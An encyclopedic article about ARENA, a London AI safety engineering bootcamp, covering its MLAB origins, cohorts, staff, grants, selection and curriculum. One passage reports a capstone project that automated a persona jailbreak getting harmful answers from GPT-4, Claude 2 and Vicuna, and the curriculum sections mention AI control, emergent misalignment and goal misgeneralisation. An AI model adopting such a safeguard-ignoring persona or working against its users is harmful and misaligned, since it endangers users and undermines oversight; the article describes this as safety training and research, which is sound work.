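# ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator: founding, cohorts and programme

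## How ARENA began and what its first two cohorts did

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time, in-person bootcamp in London for people who want to do technical AI safety work, which is research and engineering to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Over four to five weeks, it teaches machine-learning engineering through coding exercises, ending with a capstone that is either a short research project or a paper replication. Its stated mission is to give talented people the engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute to the field. After eight cohorts, it scheduled a ninth for 5 October to 6 November 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch for AI safety organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. The main taught weeks of ARENA 8.0, earlier in 2026, covered mechanistic interpretability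 (the study of the computations inside a neural network), reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding actions that lead to good outcomes) and evals (tests of a model's capabilities and tendencies, especially potentially dangerous ones).

### The shortage of engineering practice

Much of the daily work in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is writing and debugging code that trains or examines neural networks. Someone could read a lot about alignment and still be unable to do that work. O'Rourke and McDougall, in their 2023 report on ARENA's second cohort, called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for anyone starting a career in the field. They thought universities lagged far behind current research, and their participants reported that undergraduate courses had not covered the transformer, the network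 design behind most large language models. People could study alone, but many found it difficult and had few resources.

These reports come from people who had already chosen to attend a bootcamp, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was. However, an earlier bootcamp in California with the same purpose had attracted many more applicants than it had places, which shows that there was demand. ARENA took its format from that bootcamp.

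### MLAB and its offshoots

That earlier course was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research organised with Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) invited applications for a three-week course from 3 to 22 January 2022. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who signs his forum posts with his first name, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. They expected about 20 people. According to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022), 28 came.

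Participants spent about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, on pair programming, in which two people work through exercises together. There were also daily lectures and readings, but the exercises took up most of the time. In the first week, participants wrote ResNet, an image-recognition network, layer by layer, then loaded in the weights of a model that someone else had already trained. They also built a small clone of PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, and spent most of that effort on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. In the second week, they did the same for two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The third week covered reinforcement learning and ways of spreading a large model over many processors, and an optional fourth week was for projects.

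Shlegeris taught this way because he believed that people learn faster by implementing small things in a careful order than by reading papers or trying to replicate whole papers at once, since they find out sooner whether they have understood. He also kept alignment mostly out of the main curriculum, which surprised some participants. He argued that alignment research on machine-learning systems needs basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so a newcomer might as well study the systems first. By his own account, the best curriculum for machine-learning jobs outside Redwood would have looked much the same. Since the content of such a course doesn't tie the skills to safety work, the selection of participants has to, and he and Nadeau wrote that their selection would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or on other causes within effective altruism,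 a movement concerned with doing the most good.

Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants (TAs) from its own course, and offered a job to a fourth participant, who declined. About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who could not start a job immediately, so four offers to participants is a high number when only about nine were available.

A second MLAB followed in August 2022, with space for about 40. Redwood Research then stopped running the bootcamp, and its website lists no plans for a third. Other groups continued to use the material. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety students around Harvard and MIT, ran the Winter ML Bootcamp (WMLB) in early 2023. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* announced it as an "MLAB-inspired" course for students with little machine-learning experience. Open Philanthropy (now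 Coefficient Giving) recommended $284,629 for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a student research programme. *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK* (Barnard, Hardie and colleagues) advertised up to 20 places on a nine-day camp that used the first two weeks of the MLAB curriculum. *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023) advertised a two-week successor for March and April 2023.

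### The founding and the first cohort

Callum McDougall came to ARENA through these courses. He got his first grounding in one of the interpretability results he later taught from a talk at the second MLAB, and he explained the same result to participants at the Boston winter bootcamp. McDougall writes in his forum profile that he founded ARENA, and he names no co-founder. He has since spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and has worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

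ARENA ran its first cohort before May 2023. When it called for applicants that April, it was already recruiting for a "second iteration", which O'Rourke and McDougall say was shaped partly by feedback from the first. Funding had also started by then, with an $18,800 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2023.

ARENA took exercises as well as pair programming from MLAB. In *How ARENA course material gets made* (2024), McDougall credits the people who worked on the two MLABs with the exercises that underpin most of ARENA's first chapter. He told an applicant who had already attended WMLB that the first week of MLAB or WMLB matched ARENA's first week quite closely. ARENA had mostly added working habits to that week, such as testing and debugging code properly and using GPT models as an aid. He suggested that the applicant join partway through the second week.

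ARENA also drew on alignment researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, a self-study course of readings and exercises. For interpretability, it used tutorial notebooks by Neel Nanda, a researcher in that field. The notebooks mix explanation with code the reader can run, and several sections of the transformers chapter started from them.

McDougall built one set of exercises from existing research on indirect object identification, the task a language model performs when it reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". Researchers had worked out which parts of GPT-2 do this. McDougall started from a demonstration notebook by Nanda, replicated the research paper's main results in code over one intense weekend, and then cut his code into pieces that a student could write. The exercises centre on path patching, in which the experimenter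 runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies the internal signal along one connection from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer shifts. A large shift means that the connection matters for the task. McDougall had written several variants of the method, some of them complicated, so he made the simplest the first exercise and built up from there. He was likely to turn points where he had got stuck into hints.

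### ARENA 2.0

The second cohort, ARENA 2.0, ran for six weeks from 22 May to 30 June 2023, twice as long as MLAB. The extra time was for studying the material in more depth and for supervised project work. The cohort met in the WeWork offices at Moorgate in London, which ARENA shared with SERI MATS, now called MATS. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for a London extension of MATS's third cohort, describes MATS as a seminar and independent research programme that gives promising people talks, workshops and mentorship in alignment. ARENA's organisers hoped that participants would see up close what safety research is like as a job.

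The organisers planned for 15 to 25 participants and asked for strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, the same standard as MLAB. They planned to pay stipends of $3,000 to $4,500 for the six weeks, enough to cover accommodation, and to cover travel, lunch and dinner separately. Open Philanthropy supported the programme through two grants, one of them to Conjecture, the London AI company that hosted it.

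A typical day ran from nine to five on weekdays, starting with a short reading and continuing with exercises in pairs. The later chapters left more room for participants to choose what to pursue. There were five chapters, and the organisers changed the balance between two of them after the call for applicants:

| Chapter | Days planned | Days as run | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | 5 | 5 | Neural networks, optimisation, backpropagation |
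| 1. Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 9 | 8 | Building GPT-2, then studying the insides of language models |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 6 | 7 | From simple tabular methods to training on human feedback |
| 3. Training at scale | 4 | 4 | Graphics processors (GPUs), distributed computing, parallelism |
| 4. Capstone projects | 6 | The remaining days | Independent work, alone or in groups |

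The reinforcement learning chapter started with problems small enough for a program to keep a table of how good each action is in each situation. It moved on to deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, and to proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the system's behaviour can change in one update. Its last topic was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The material on training at scale covered what to do when one processor is too small or too slow. Engineers can split the data between copies of the model, divide single layers among processors, or put a different group of layers on each processor.

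### What the participants reported

Sixteen people answered the exit survey. Fourteen strongly agreed that they had gained skills they would need in their ideal job, and the other two agreed. Thirteen strongly agreed that they now had more valuable connections in the field. Only five strongly agreed that they had become more confident of being a good fit for alignment work, while seven agreed, three were neutral and one disagreed. This spread is not a bad sign, because the course is partly a test of fit and some people should find out that the work does not suit them.

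Ratings of the chapters varied much more. Transformers and mechanistic interpretability had a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and well-structured material. Reinforcement learning and training at scale each had a median of 7 for challenge, but only 6 and 5 respectively for structure. People who had come to learn about RLHF or large-scale training said they had learned a little and wanted more depth. The exercises in those parts relied on ready-made software libraries, which hid details that learners need to see, and participants would have preferred to build things from first principles, as MLAB had taught. O'Rourke and McDougall attributed much of the drop to the fact that far fewer people had tested the later chapters than the first two.

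The chapter on training at scale had the lowest score for structure, but most participants said that they could not have learned the material without ARENA. Most also said this of the interpretability chapter, which had a rating of 8 out of 10.

All of this is self-reported, and the organisers collected it at the end of the course, when goodwill tends to be high. There was no comparison group, and nobody tested skills before and after. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that the programme's counterfactual impact, meaning what would not have happened without it, was hard to measure when other courses and online materials existed. They argued that competition for places on those courses made another one worthwhile, and that online study tends to be less rigorous and worse for meeting people.

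### Capstones and first jobs

The capstone projects are firmer evidence, because people outside the programme can read the results. One group tried to find the source of goal misgeneralisation in a maze-solving neural network that the alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues had already investigated. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal coincided with the intended one during training. Another project traced how a language model stores information at different positions in a long prompt and collects it when needed. A third searched GPT2-XL for "truth directions", patterns of internal activity that distinguish true statements from false ones.

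The most striking results came from a project outside interpretability, which automated an attack that gets a chatbot to adopt a persona willing to ignore its safeguards. The attack got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B in tests across 43 categories of misuse. Several participants kept working on their capstones long after the course ended. But the organisers chose these four projects as the most impressive, and several had experienced researchers as mentors, so they are weak evidence of what a typical participant could do alone after five weeks.

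Right after the programme, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA asking about suitable participants. This shows interest in the skills ARENA teaches, though an enquiry takes a recruiter little effort. By the time of the report, one participant had joined OpenAI's DC Evals team and another had reached the final rounds of interviews for a research engineering post at DeepMind. Many of the cohort were undergraduates who would not be looking for jobs for a year or two, so the number hired within about three months is a poor measure of the programme's success. Others went back to university, applied for grants or took up short research fellowships. Some left more interested in AI governance than when they came. The organisers had not expected this from a technical course, and it led them to consider governance reading groups and speakers for later cohorts.

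### What the organisers decided to change

Cost was the main argument against a third run. O'Rourke and McDougall called the programme "quite expensive" and thought they could keep most of its value for much less money, partly by moving to cheaper desks at LISA. They also sketched a four-week curriculum to replace the six-week one.

The organisers also had to consider whether there were enough jobs, since posts at the leading safety laboratories were few and hard to get. They judged that demand for very skilled people still justified the course, and pointed to the hire at OpenAI and the near miss at DeepMind. Those two cases are weak evidence about the whole job market. The organisers also put some weight on a longer route, in which people go from ARENA to a research programme such as SERI MATS before looking for permanent work.

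The success of the free online material complicated the decision, because an in-person cohort added relatively less if so many people could benefit without coming to London. More than 2,800 people had visited the site hosting the exercises, and a Slack group for remote learners had over 300 members. In the SERI MATS cohort that Nanda taught, 6 of 15 participants named the ARENA material among their three most helpful resources. The organisers accepted this argument, but replied that watching a room of people work through the exercises was one of the fastest ways to find flaws in the material.

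The organisers dropped the separate chapter on training at scale and planned to move its most important parts into the other chapters. They also planned more exercises in which participants would write the code from scratch. Capstones would be judged by common standards for depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality, so that the next report could draw on more than a questionnaire. The organisers admitted that the reading groups had been poorly organised and planned to match them to the taught material, for instance by discussing badly specified rewards in the same week as the RLHF exercises.

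The last change concerned mechanistic interpretability, which had taken up a very large share of the course. There were good reasons for this, since beginners can get results quickly without much prior knowledge or computing power, and there are plenty of open problems. But O'Rourke and McDougall also suspected that the subject was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much teaching material on it. They wanted to give more room to other ways of working with a model's internals, such as altering its internal activity while it runs. They also wanted to spend more time on adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check).

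The organisers moved cautiously because good exercises in these areas needed help from specialists, and because they worried that high-quality public teaching material on any of them might also speed up research into making AI more capable. In the third cohort, subfields that did not yet have ARENA exercises would appear only as options for paper replication at the end of the course.

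## Move to LISA, new staff and funding, 2023 to 2026

The third cohort, ARENA 3.0, followed the cheaper plan. It ran for four weeks, from 8 January to 2 February 2024, and was the first to meet at LISA. ARENA published the call for applicants, by Callum McDougall and Kathryn O'Rourke, on 7 November 2023.

Participants in the third cohort got less money than those in the second. The second cohort's planned stipends, meant to cover accommodation, were $500 to $750 a week. For the third, ARENA replaced stipends with £1,000 towards housing (£250 a week), £500 for travel and up to £500 for a visa, and it covered meals and office space. The course was also two weeks shorter, with one week each for deep learning fundamentals, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and replicating a paper. People who already knew the fundamentals could skip the first week.

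ARENA also planned a virtual programme for 20 to 40 people who could not come to London, alongside the 10 to 15 in the office. It would use a platform belonging to BlueDot, which runs online courses in AI safety. Virtual participants would work full time on the same weekly topics, but ARENA expected them to finish fewer exercises and promised to label the optional ones. They would send in their code at the end of each day and could ask for feedback on parts of it. ARENA supplied computing power to the people in London, while those online would mostly use Google Colab, which runs code in a web browser, and could claim back the subscription. Anyone near London could visit the office for short periods.

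Eleven people took part in person. ARENA's reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts cover only in-person participants, and it advertised the ninth as an in-person programme.

### Neighbours at LISA

O'Rourke and McDougall had wanted to move to LISA partly because its desks were cheaper and partly because of the people who worked there. When ARENA announced the third cohort, the office already housed BlueDot, Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), the start-up Leap Labs, the London cohort of MATS and several independent researchers. ARENA expected that sharing an office with them would lead to useful discussions about research agendas and give participants a better idea of what a job in AI safety involves. The second cohort had shared offices with MATS at Moorgate for much the same reason.

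According to ARENA, about 80 to 100 people were working at LISA by the autumn of 2024. One participant in the fourth cohort met a team there from LASR, another research programme, whose project was very similar to the participant's work elsewhere, and learned a few things from them. Such meetings mostly happened over food, and participants in the eighth cohort repeatedly told ARENA that they learned most about the wider field at shared lunches and dinners. Being at LISA also makes it easier for ARENA to find speakers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave talks to every cohort from the fifth to the eighth.

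These accounts come from participants who were enjoying the programme and had no other ARENA to compare it with. We can't tell from them how much of the effect came from LISA and how much from spending a month with 30 people who share an interest. But some of the contacts they described, like the one with the LASR team, were with people outside the cohort, whom they would not have met in a rented classroom.

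By 2026, the other tenants ARENA listed included the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and several more training and research programmes, such as LASR Labs, PIBBSS and Pivotal. Some ARENA alumni have gone on to LASR and Pivotal, so participants may now meet people from programmes they later apply to.

### The cohorts so far

ARENA tripled its number of participants between the third and fourth cohorts. It then started to run the programme more often, with two cohorts in 2025 and three scheduled for 2026.

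| Cohort | Dates | Venue | Length | In-person participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Before May 2023 | – | – | – |
| 2.0 | 22 May to 30 June 2023 | WeWork, Moorgate | 6 weeks | 15 to 25 planned; 16 answered the exit survey |
| 3.0 | 8 January to 2 February 2024 | LISA | 4 weeks | 11 |
| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | LISA | 5 weeks | 33 |
| 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | LISA | 5 weeks | 28 |
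| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | LISA | 5 weeks | 27 |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | LISA | 5 weeks | 29 |
| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | LISA | 5 weeks | 27 started, 26 finished |
| 9.0 | 5 October to 6 November 2026 | LISA | 5 weeks | About 30 expected |

The first week has been optional since the third cohort, so some people attend for a week less than the table shows. The extra week in the fourth cohort made room for new material on evals. The six cohorts from 3.0 to 8.0 started with 155 people in total. ARENA aims for 30 people per cohort and attributed the smaller number in the fifth to visa and availability problems.

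### A new team

Up to the third cohort, the programme depended heavily on its founder, McDougall, who wrote much of the material and taught throughout ARENA 3.0. For the fourth cohort, ARENA had a new team, with James Fox as director, Chloe Li as programme lead and Gracie Green in charge of operations. Li and James Hindmarch designed the curriculum, and a rotating group of TAs took over the teaching of the 33 participants.

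The team changed again within months. ARENA was advertising for an operations lead when it published its report on the fourth cohort, and Joly Scriven had the job by the fifth, in April 2025. By then Hindmarch had become programme lead and Fox had moved into an advisory role. David Quarel was head TA, a post ARENA says he "resumed".

Hindmarch, Scriven and Quarel kept these roles through the eighth cohort. Nicky Pochinkov taught on all four of those cohorts and also ran the computing infrastructure from the sixth onwards. The other TAs have varied between cohorts and included Li, who returned to teach on the sixth.

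This stability makes the later cohorts easier to compare with each other than with the earlier ones. When ARENA called its seventh cohort's results the best "since this group of staff started running ARENA", it was comparing three cohorts with the same leaders and almost the same structure.

McDougall, ARENA's founder, has stayed involved despite taking research jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was a TA and guest speaker for the eighth cohort, and ARENA credits him and Quarel with designing most of the curriculum. In early 2026 he wrote a new chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that each take a day or two. ARENA can run without him in charge, but it still relies on him for much of its writing.

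That is a weakness for a course on AI safety, where ARENA says techniques can become obsolete within months. After the seventh cohort, ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026, but the staff it listed for the eighth cohort did not include one. Quarel and Hindmarch, who were already running and teaching the programme, wrote some of that cohort's new material.

### Grants

ARENA's known funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. After its first grant of $18,800 in February 2023, the funder made two much larger grants through other organisations. It recommended $223,569 for Conjecture, and the other grant gave $146,165 to AI Safety Support, which helps people enter the field. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy and publishes many of the same grants, dates the second award to May 2023 in *AI Safety Support*, the month the second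 cohort began. The two grants totalled $369,734, which helps explain why the organisers called that cohort expensive.

The next grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2023, was much smaller, at £100,000 ($127,350). ARENA opened applications for its cheaper third cohort the same month. Another grant followed in July 2024, two months before the fourth cohort. After an update that August, Open Philanthropy lists the amount as £245,895 (about $318,272).

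Open Philanthropy recommended the largest grant in January 2025, initially £817,200 (about $1 million), more than three times the previous award. According to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, the grant rose by £28,590 to £845,790 (about $1,037,061) in an update dated May 2025. The six grants total about $1.87 million.

Open Philanthropy classified its 2023 grants to ARENA under its work on risks from advanced AI, and its grants from July 2024 onward under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which aims to increase the number of people and organisations able to work on such risks. The newer category fits ARENA because the programme mainly trains people, with research as a by-product of the capstone week.

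ARENA described its seventh cohort, in January and February 2026, as part of its "2025 grant period", which suggests that newer funding paid for the eighth. In its report on the eighth cohort, ARENA again thanked Coefficient Giving for its support. ARENA charges no fees, so if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, it would have to replace most or all of its known income.

### What a place costs

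Open Philanthropy did not tie these grants to particular cohorts, so dividing them by the number of participants would give a misleading cost per participant. A reader of ARENA's report on the fourth cohort assumed the £245,895 had paid for that cohort. The timing makes this plausible, but the grant could also have paid for writing material or preparing the next cohort.

Another reader had complained that the report gave no costs, which made it impossible to compare ARENA with other training programmes. This reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to find out that AI safety didn't suit them, when a hackathon could serve the same purpose. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical programmes in the field. It said that it chose participants carefully and that an extra participant cost relatively little, because it paid for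 travel and accommodation but no stipend. It added that a hackathon could give people some initial exposure, while ARENA gave them four weeks of thorough training.

The reply gave no figure and addressed only the cost of adding one more participant, a narrower question than the reader had asked. That cost matters when deciding whether to make a cohort bigger, but a funder deciding whether to support ARENA at all needs to know the full cost, including salaries, TAs, desks and computing. ARENA had a better case on the hackathon, because people can't tell from a weekend project whether they enjoy weeks of difficult engineering.

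ARENA has also increased its financial support for participants since the third cohort. For the ninth, it promised to cover all travel to and from London, visa costs, accommodation and meals, instead of contributing fixed sums. It still offered no stipend to make up for five weeks' lost pay.

Housing has been the organisers' biggest problem. Participants in the fourth cohort reported maintenance problems and long journeys, and some said these had affected their learning. For the fifth, ARENA increased the budget, booked earlier and inspected every property. The sixth cohort stayed in Airbnbs within about 30 minutes of the office. The seventh stayed in one block near LISA. ARENA found this slightly more expensive but very popular, because participants got to know each other in the evenings.

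The eighth cohort also stayed together, but in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from LISA. Their accommodation had no air conditioning, and London had a series of heatwaves. ARENA now requires air conditioning in summer and plans to give more weight to distance from LISA. These criteria will narrow the options, which are already limited because high summer demand for group accommodation pushes up prices.

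### Courses built on the material

ARENA's exercises are free to use, and other organisations have built courses on them. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) runs a two-week bootcamp called ARBOx. According to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, the run from 30 June to 11 July 2025 included ARENA content, and participants built a small version of GPT-2, learned interpretability techniques and replicated research papers. OAISI has announced a fourth run, according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Bootcamp Oxford offers technical and generalist tracks*. ML4Good's short bootcamps and the part-time programme TARA also draw on the curriculum.

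These courses have changed how ARENA thinks about its work. After the fifth cohort, ARENA decided that further improvements to the London programme would bring only marginal gains, and that its limited resources would do more good for people studying elsewhere. It called the outside courses "ARENA clones", and later "ARENA satellites". It planned to record lectures, make walkthroughs of the main exercises and write guidebooks for outside TAs. It also invited someone to run the curriculum in the San Francisco Bay Area. After the sixth cohort, it repeated the invitation and also planned to write material for a broader audience than the people it would admit to London.

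Part of this has happened. By the time it reported on the seventh cohort, ARENA had put all its material on one new website, replacing a separate set of pages for each chapter. It planned to add user accounts and progress tracking. The new site is somewhat more convenient for independent learners, but it doesn't give them a partner to work with or a TA to ask.

### Room to grow

After the eighth cohort, the organisers put more emphasis on teaching in person. One participant told ARENA that the course had not taught the material much faster than self-study would have. Its main benefit, they said, was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". ARENA said this was a large part of what its in-person programmes offer and a key reason to "scale up in the near future". If that is right, the free website can't fully replace a place in London. It also strengthens the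 case for the satellites, because a course in Oxford can provide structure and company too.

Growing at LISA will be difficult. Four of the 26 people who finished the eighth cohort said the office had become so congested that they found it hard to concentrate. Participants mentioned talks beside the main working area, too little room to move around the desks, and delays at the entrance, which has a new turnstile and app-based entry. The average rating for being based at LISA fell from 9.9 out of 10 in the seventh cohort to 9.4 in the eighth, although 21 people gave it full marks and some enjoyed the bustle.

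ARENA attributed the increased crowding at LISA to the office's growing popularity. ARENA's numbers can't explain it, since the eighth cohort was slightly smaller than the seventh. The office could therefore get fuller even if ARENA stayed the same size, and larger cohorts would add to the crowding. More frequent cohorts might not, since the three scheduled for 2026 took up only 15 weeks of the year, but they would need more time from a small staff and from TAs who often have other jobs.

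## How participants are chosen and what they do for five weeks

ARENA still takes about 30 people at a time, and competition for places has become much tighter. It received 571 applications for the eighth cohort, up from about 370 for the seventh. Twenty-seven people started the eighth cohort, or 4.7% of applicants, compared with about 9% for the fourth.

### Form, test and interview

Applicants start with a form, which ARENA expects to take no more than 90 minutes. The second step is a coding test in the style of LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles that people use to prepare for software job interviews. The last step is an online interview about the applicant's background and interests.

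For the eighth cohort, this process took seven weeks. Applications opened on 24 February 2026, and applicants heard the result on 15 April, about six weeks before the course began. Selection for the fourth cohort had taken only about a month, and several participants said this gave them too little time to arrange five weeks' leave from work. ARENA thought it had probably lost strong candidates as a result.

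ARENA mainly looks for people who are likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development, and who have the technical aptitude for safety research and engineering, especially in Python. Applicants also need some linear algebra, calculus and probability. The coding test gives direct evidence of programming skill, but solving a short puzzle with a known answer is very different from debugging a neural network that runs without errors and learns the wrong thing.

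It is harder to judge what someone will do with the skills. ARENA acknowledges the skills are useful for both kinds of work, so, as at MLAB, much depends on choosing the right people. ARENA asks applicants how they could best contribute to technical AI safety and how the course would help. It also favours people who can show they have already engaged seriously with the subject. It keeps some details of its selection private to avoid problems in later rounds.

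For the same reason, ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels, such as its own mailing list, AI safety Slack groups and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. It wants to reach people who already know something about AI safety, though this means good engineers who have never come across the field are unlikely to see the advertisement.

ARENA's report gives two figures for the number of offers made for the eighth cohort, 30 in the summary and 35 in the body. According to the body, eight of the 35 could not attend, which is consistent with the 27 who started. Between 5% and 6% of applicants got an offer, depending on which figure is right.

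### Who gets in

| Cohort | Applications | Selected | Took part | Experienced software engineers | Held or were pursuing a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | About 350 | 33 | 33 | 10 | 4 |
| 5.0 | About 350 | 33 | 28 | 5 | 11 |
| 6.0 | About 280 | 31 | 27 | 6 | 7 |
| 7.0 | About 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 29 | 7 | 7 |
| 8.0 | 571 | 30 or 35 | 27 | 4 | 12 |

For the fourth cohort, "experienced" means more than four years as a software engineer, and for the others it means about a year or more. The last two figures for the eighth cohort cover the 26 people who finished.

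ARENA describes its earlier cohorts as weighted towards mid-career software engineers who wanted to change field. The eighth cohort drew more on universities and on people already in AI safety. Eight of its participants came from safety jobs or fellowships, compared with three AI safety researchers in the seventh. However, the eighth cohort's category is broad and includes people who had just finished another training programme. Many of the academics came from fields far from machine learning, including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

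This has not been a steady trend. The fifth cohort already had 11 people with or studying for PhDs, and eight alignment researchers. ARENA had not set out to recruit more academics for that cohort, and thought its preference for applicants with a record of engagement in AI safety might explain the change. The sixth cohort, by contrast, included four undergraduates, and ARENA gives its age range as 18 to 53.

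People already working in AI safety most reliably meet ARENA's first criterion, but they need the least help to enter the field. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme. It looks for good programmers who already care about AI safety but have gaps in their knowledge of the relevant machine learning.

Money may also affect who comes, because ARENA requires full-time attendance and covers expenses but pays no stipend. Attending for five weeks is probably easier for a doctoral student whose funding continues than for an engineer who has to take unpaid leave.

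### The five weeks

A few weeks before the course, ARENA sends participants about eight hours of reading and exercises on linear algebra, PyTorch and einops, a small library for rearranging arrays of numbers. The course then covers five subjects, one per week.

The first week, on the fundamentals of deep learning, is optional for people who already know the material and could not otherwise attend. Six people skipped it in the seventh cohort and two in the eighth. Participants build a residual network (ResNet), as at MLAB. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which lets the training signal reach the early layers of a deep network without fading. Participants also study backpropagation and optimisation, and learn to search for good training settings.

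In the second week, on transformers and interpretability, participants build their own GPT-2. They write the code that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, the attention layers that let each position draw on earlier ones, and the final step that gives a probability for every possible next token. They then study how such models work internally. One early topic is induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. After the core exercises, participants choose from a larger set on topics such as circuit discovery and model editing. Several people in the eighth cohort found this week more intense than the others, and some said they finished only about half of the material.

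The third week covers reinforcement learning. Participants write an agent that learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and train it in Gym, a collection of simple test environments, including one where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent makes many attempts with its current strategy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected and becomes more likely to choose them. PPO keeps each change to the strategy small. Participants then apply the same ideas to language models, including training them on human feedback.

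The fourth week covers evals. Participants work out how a model could cause harm, write a program that uses language models to generate multiple-choice questions about the relevant ability or tendency, and turn them into a benchmark. They run it in Inspect, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which puts the questions to a model and scores its answers. Later in the week, they build agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a program for running code, and choose their next step based on the results. AI control, which covers ways to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users, is an optional topic. The last week is for the capstone.

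### A normal day

Most days in the taught weeks start with a lecture and continue with pair programming, plus a little required reading. When a pair gets stuck, they can call a TA with a "summon TA" function in Slack. Participants in the eighth cohort named this among the best things about ARENA.

Participants were more divided over the lectures. About ten of the 26 had some criticism, most often that they were rushed, while a similar number praised them. Some suggested reading the material first and keeping the lecture for questions. Others wanted longer lectures and less pair programming. ARENA was considering afternoon drop-in sessions on the hardest days and one-to-one meetings with TAs that participants could book in advance.

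At the end of each day, participants scan a QR code and fill in a two-minute feedback form, which includes questions about how their pair programming went. An algorithm uses their answers to match them with the partners they work with best. After the sixth cohort, ARENA said that this approach had "already shown benefits", but gave no figures. Participants in the eighth cohort still disagreed about pair programming more than about any other part of the course.

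Guest speakers come at least twice a week from the second week on, often in the evening. The eighth cohort's speakers included researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and UK AISI. Several participants thought the evening talks were among the most useful parts of the programme for learning how different organisations do safety work and hire.

### How the exercises are written

In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall sets out three requirements for a good set of exercises. The topic should normally be an active area of research, students should learn a coding tool along with the theory, and the work shouldn't need much computing power. He wrote no exercises on causal tracing, an influential way of finding which parts of a model matter for an answer, partly because research on it was no longer very active.

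McDougall's exercises on function vectors, like those on indirect object identification, came from his own replication of the research. A function vector is a pattern of internal activity that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make a model perform that task on a new prompt. In his first draft, students extracted the vector during one run of the model and inserted it during another. He then found that nnsight, the software library he was using, could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to clarify the difference for himself. The finished exercises include a polished version of the diagram and an extra task in which students combine the two steps in their own code.

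For exercises on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, McDougall started from a notebook Anthropic had published. One of the notebook's graphing functions calculated how much of a dimension each feature takes up. He thought the idea was worth learning, so he made the calculation a separate exercise. He also tries to end each section with a graph or some output from a language model, since this is more satisfying than code that merely passes a test.

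### Changes to the curriculum

The largest addition in 2024 was a week on evals, which ARENA wrote for the fourth cohort because evals had become a crucial part of AI safety and it knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evals. The first version had bugs in the code and spent too much time on writing prompts by hand. ARENA decided to focus more on agents and on the software for running evals, and by the sixth cohort it had rebuilt the agent exercises in Inspect, which it now considers the industry standard. From the fifth cohort onwards, it also taught evals after reinforcement learning, but saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either subject.

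After the seventh cohort, ARENA updated the course with what it calls its biggest expansion ever. McDougall's new chapter on alignment science includes exercises on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Other exercises cover thought anchors, which are sentences in a model's written reasoning that have an unusually large effect on its conclusion, and investigator agents, which search for bad behaviour in other models.

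The interpretability week gained new exercises on linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a piece of information can be read from a model's internal activity. Probes had been a topic since at least the fourth cohort. ARENA also introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams that trace how features inside a model contribute to a particular output, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

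The main addition to the reinforcement learning week was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a language model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example by checking a maths solution or running code, whereas RLHF relies on human preferences. Developers rely heavily on RLVR to train models that reason step by step, so anyone studying those models needs to understand it.

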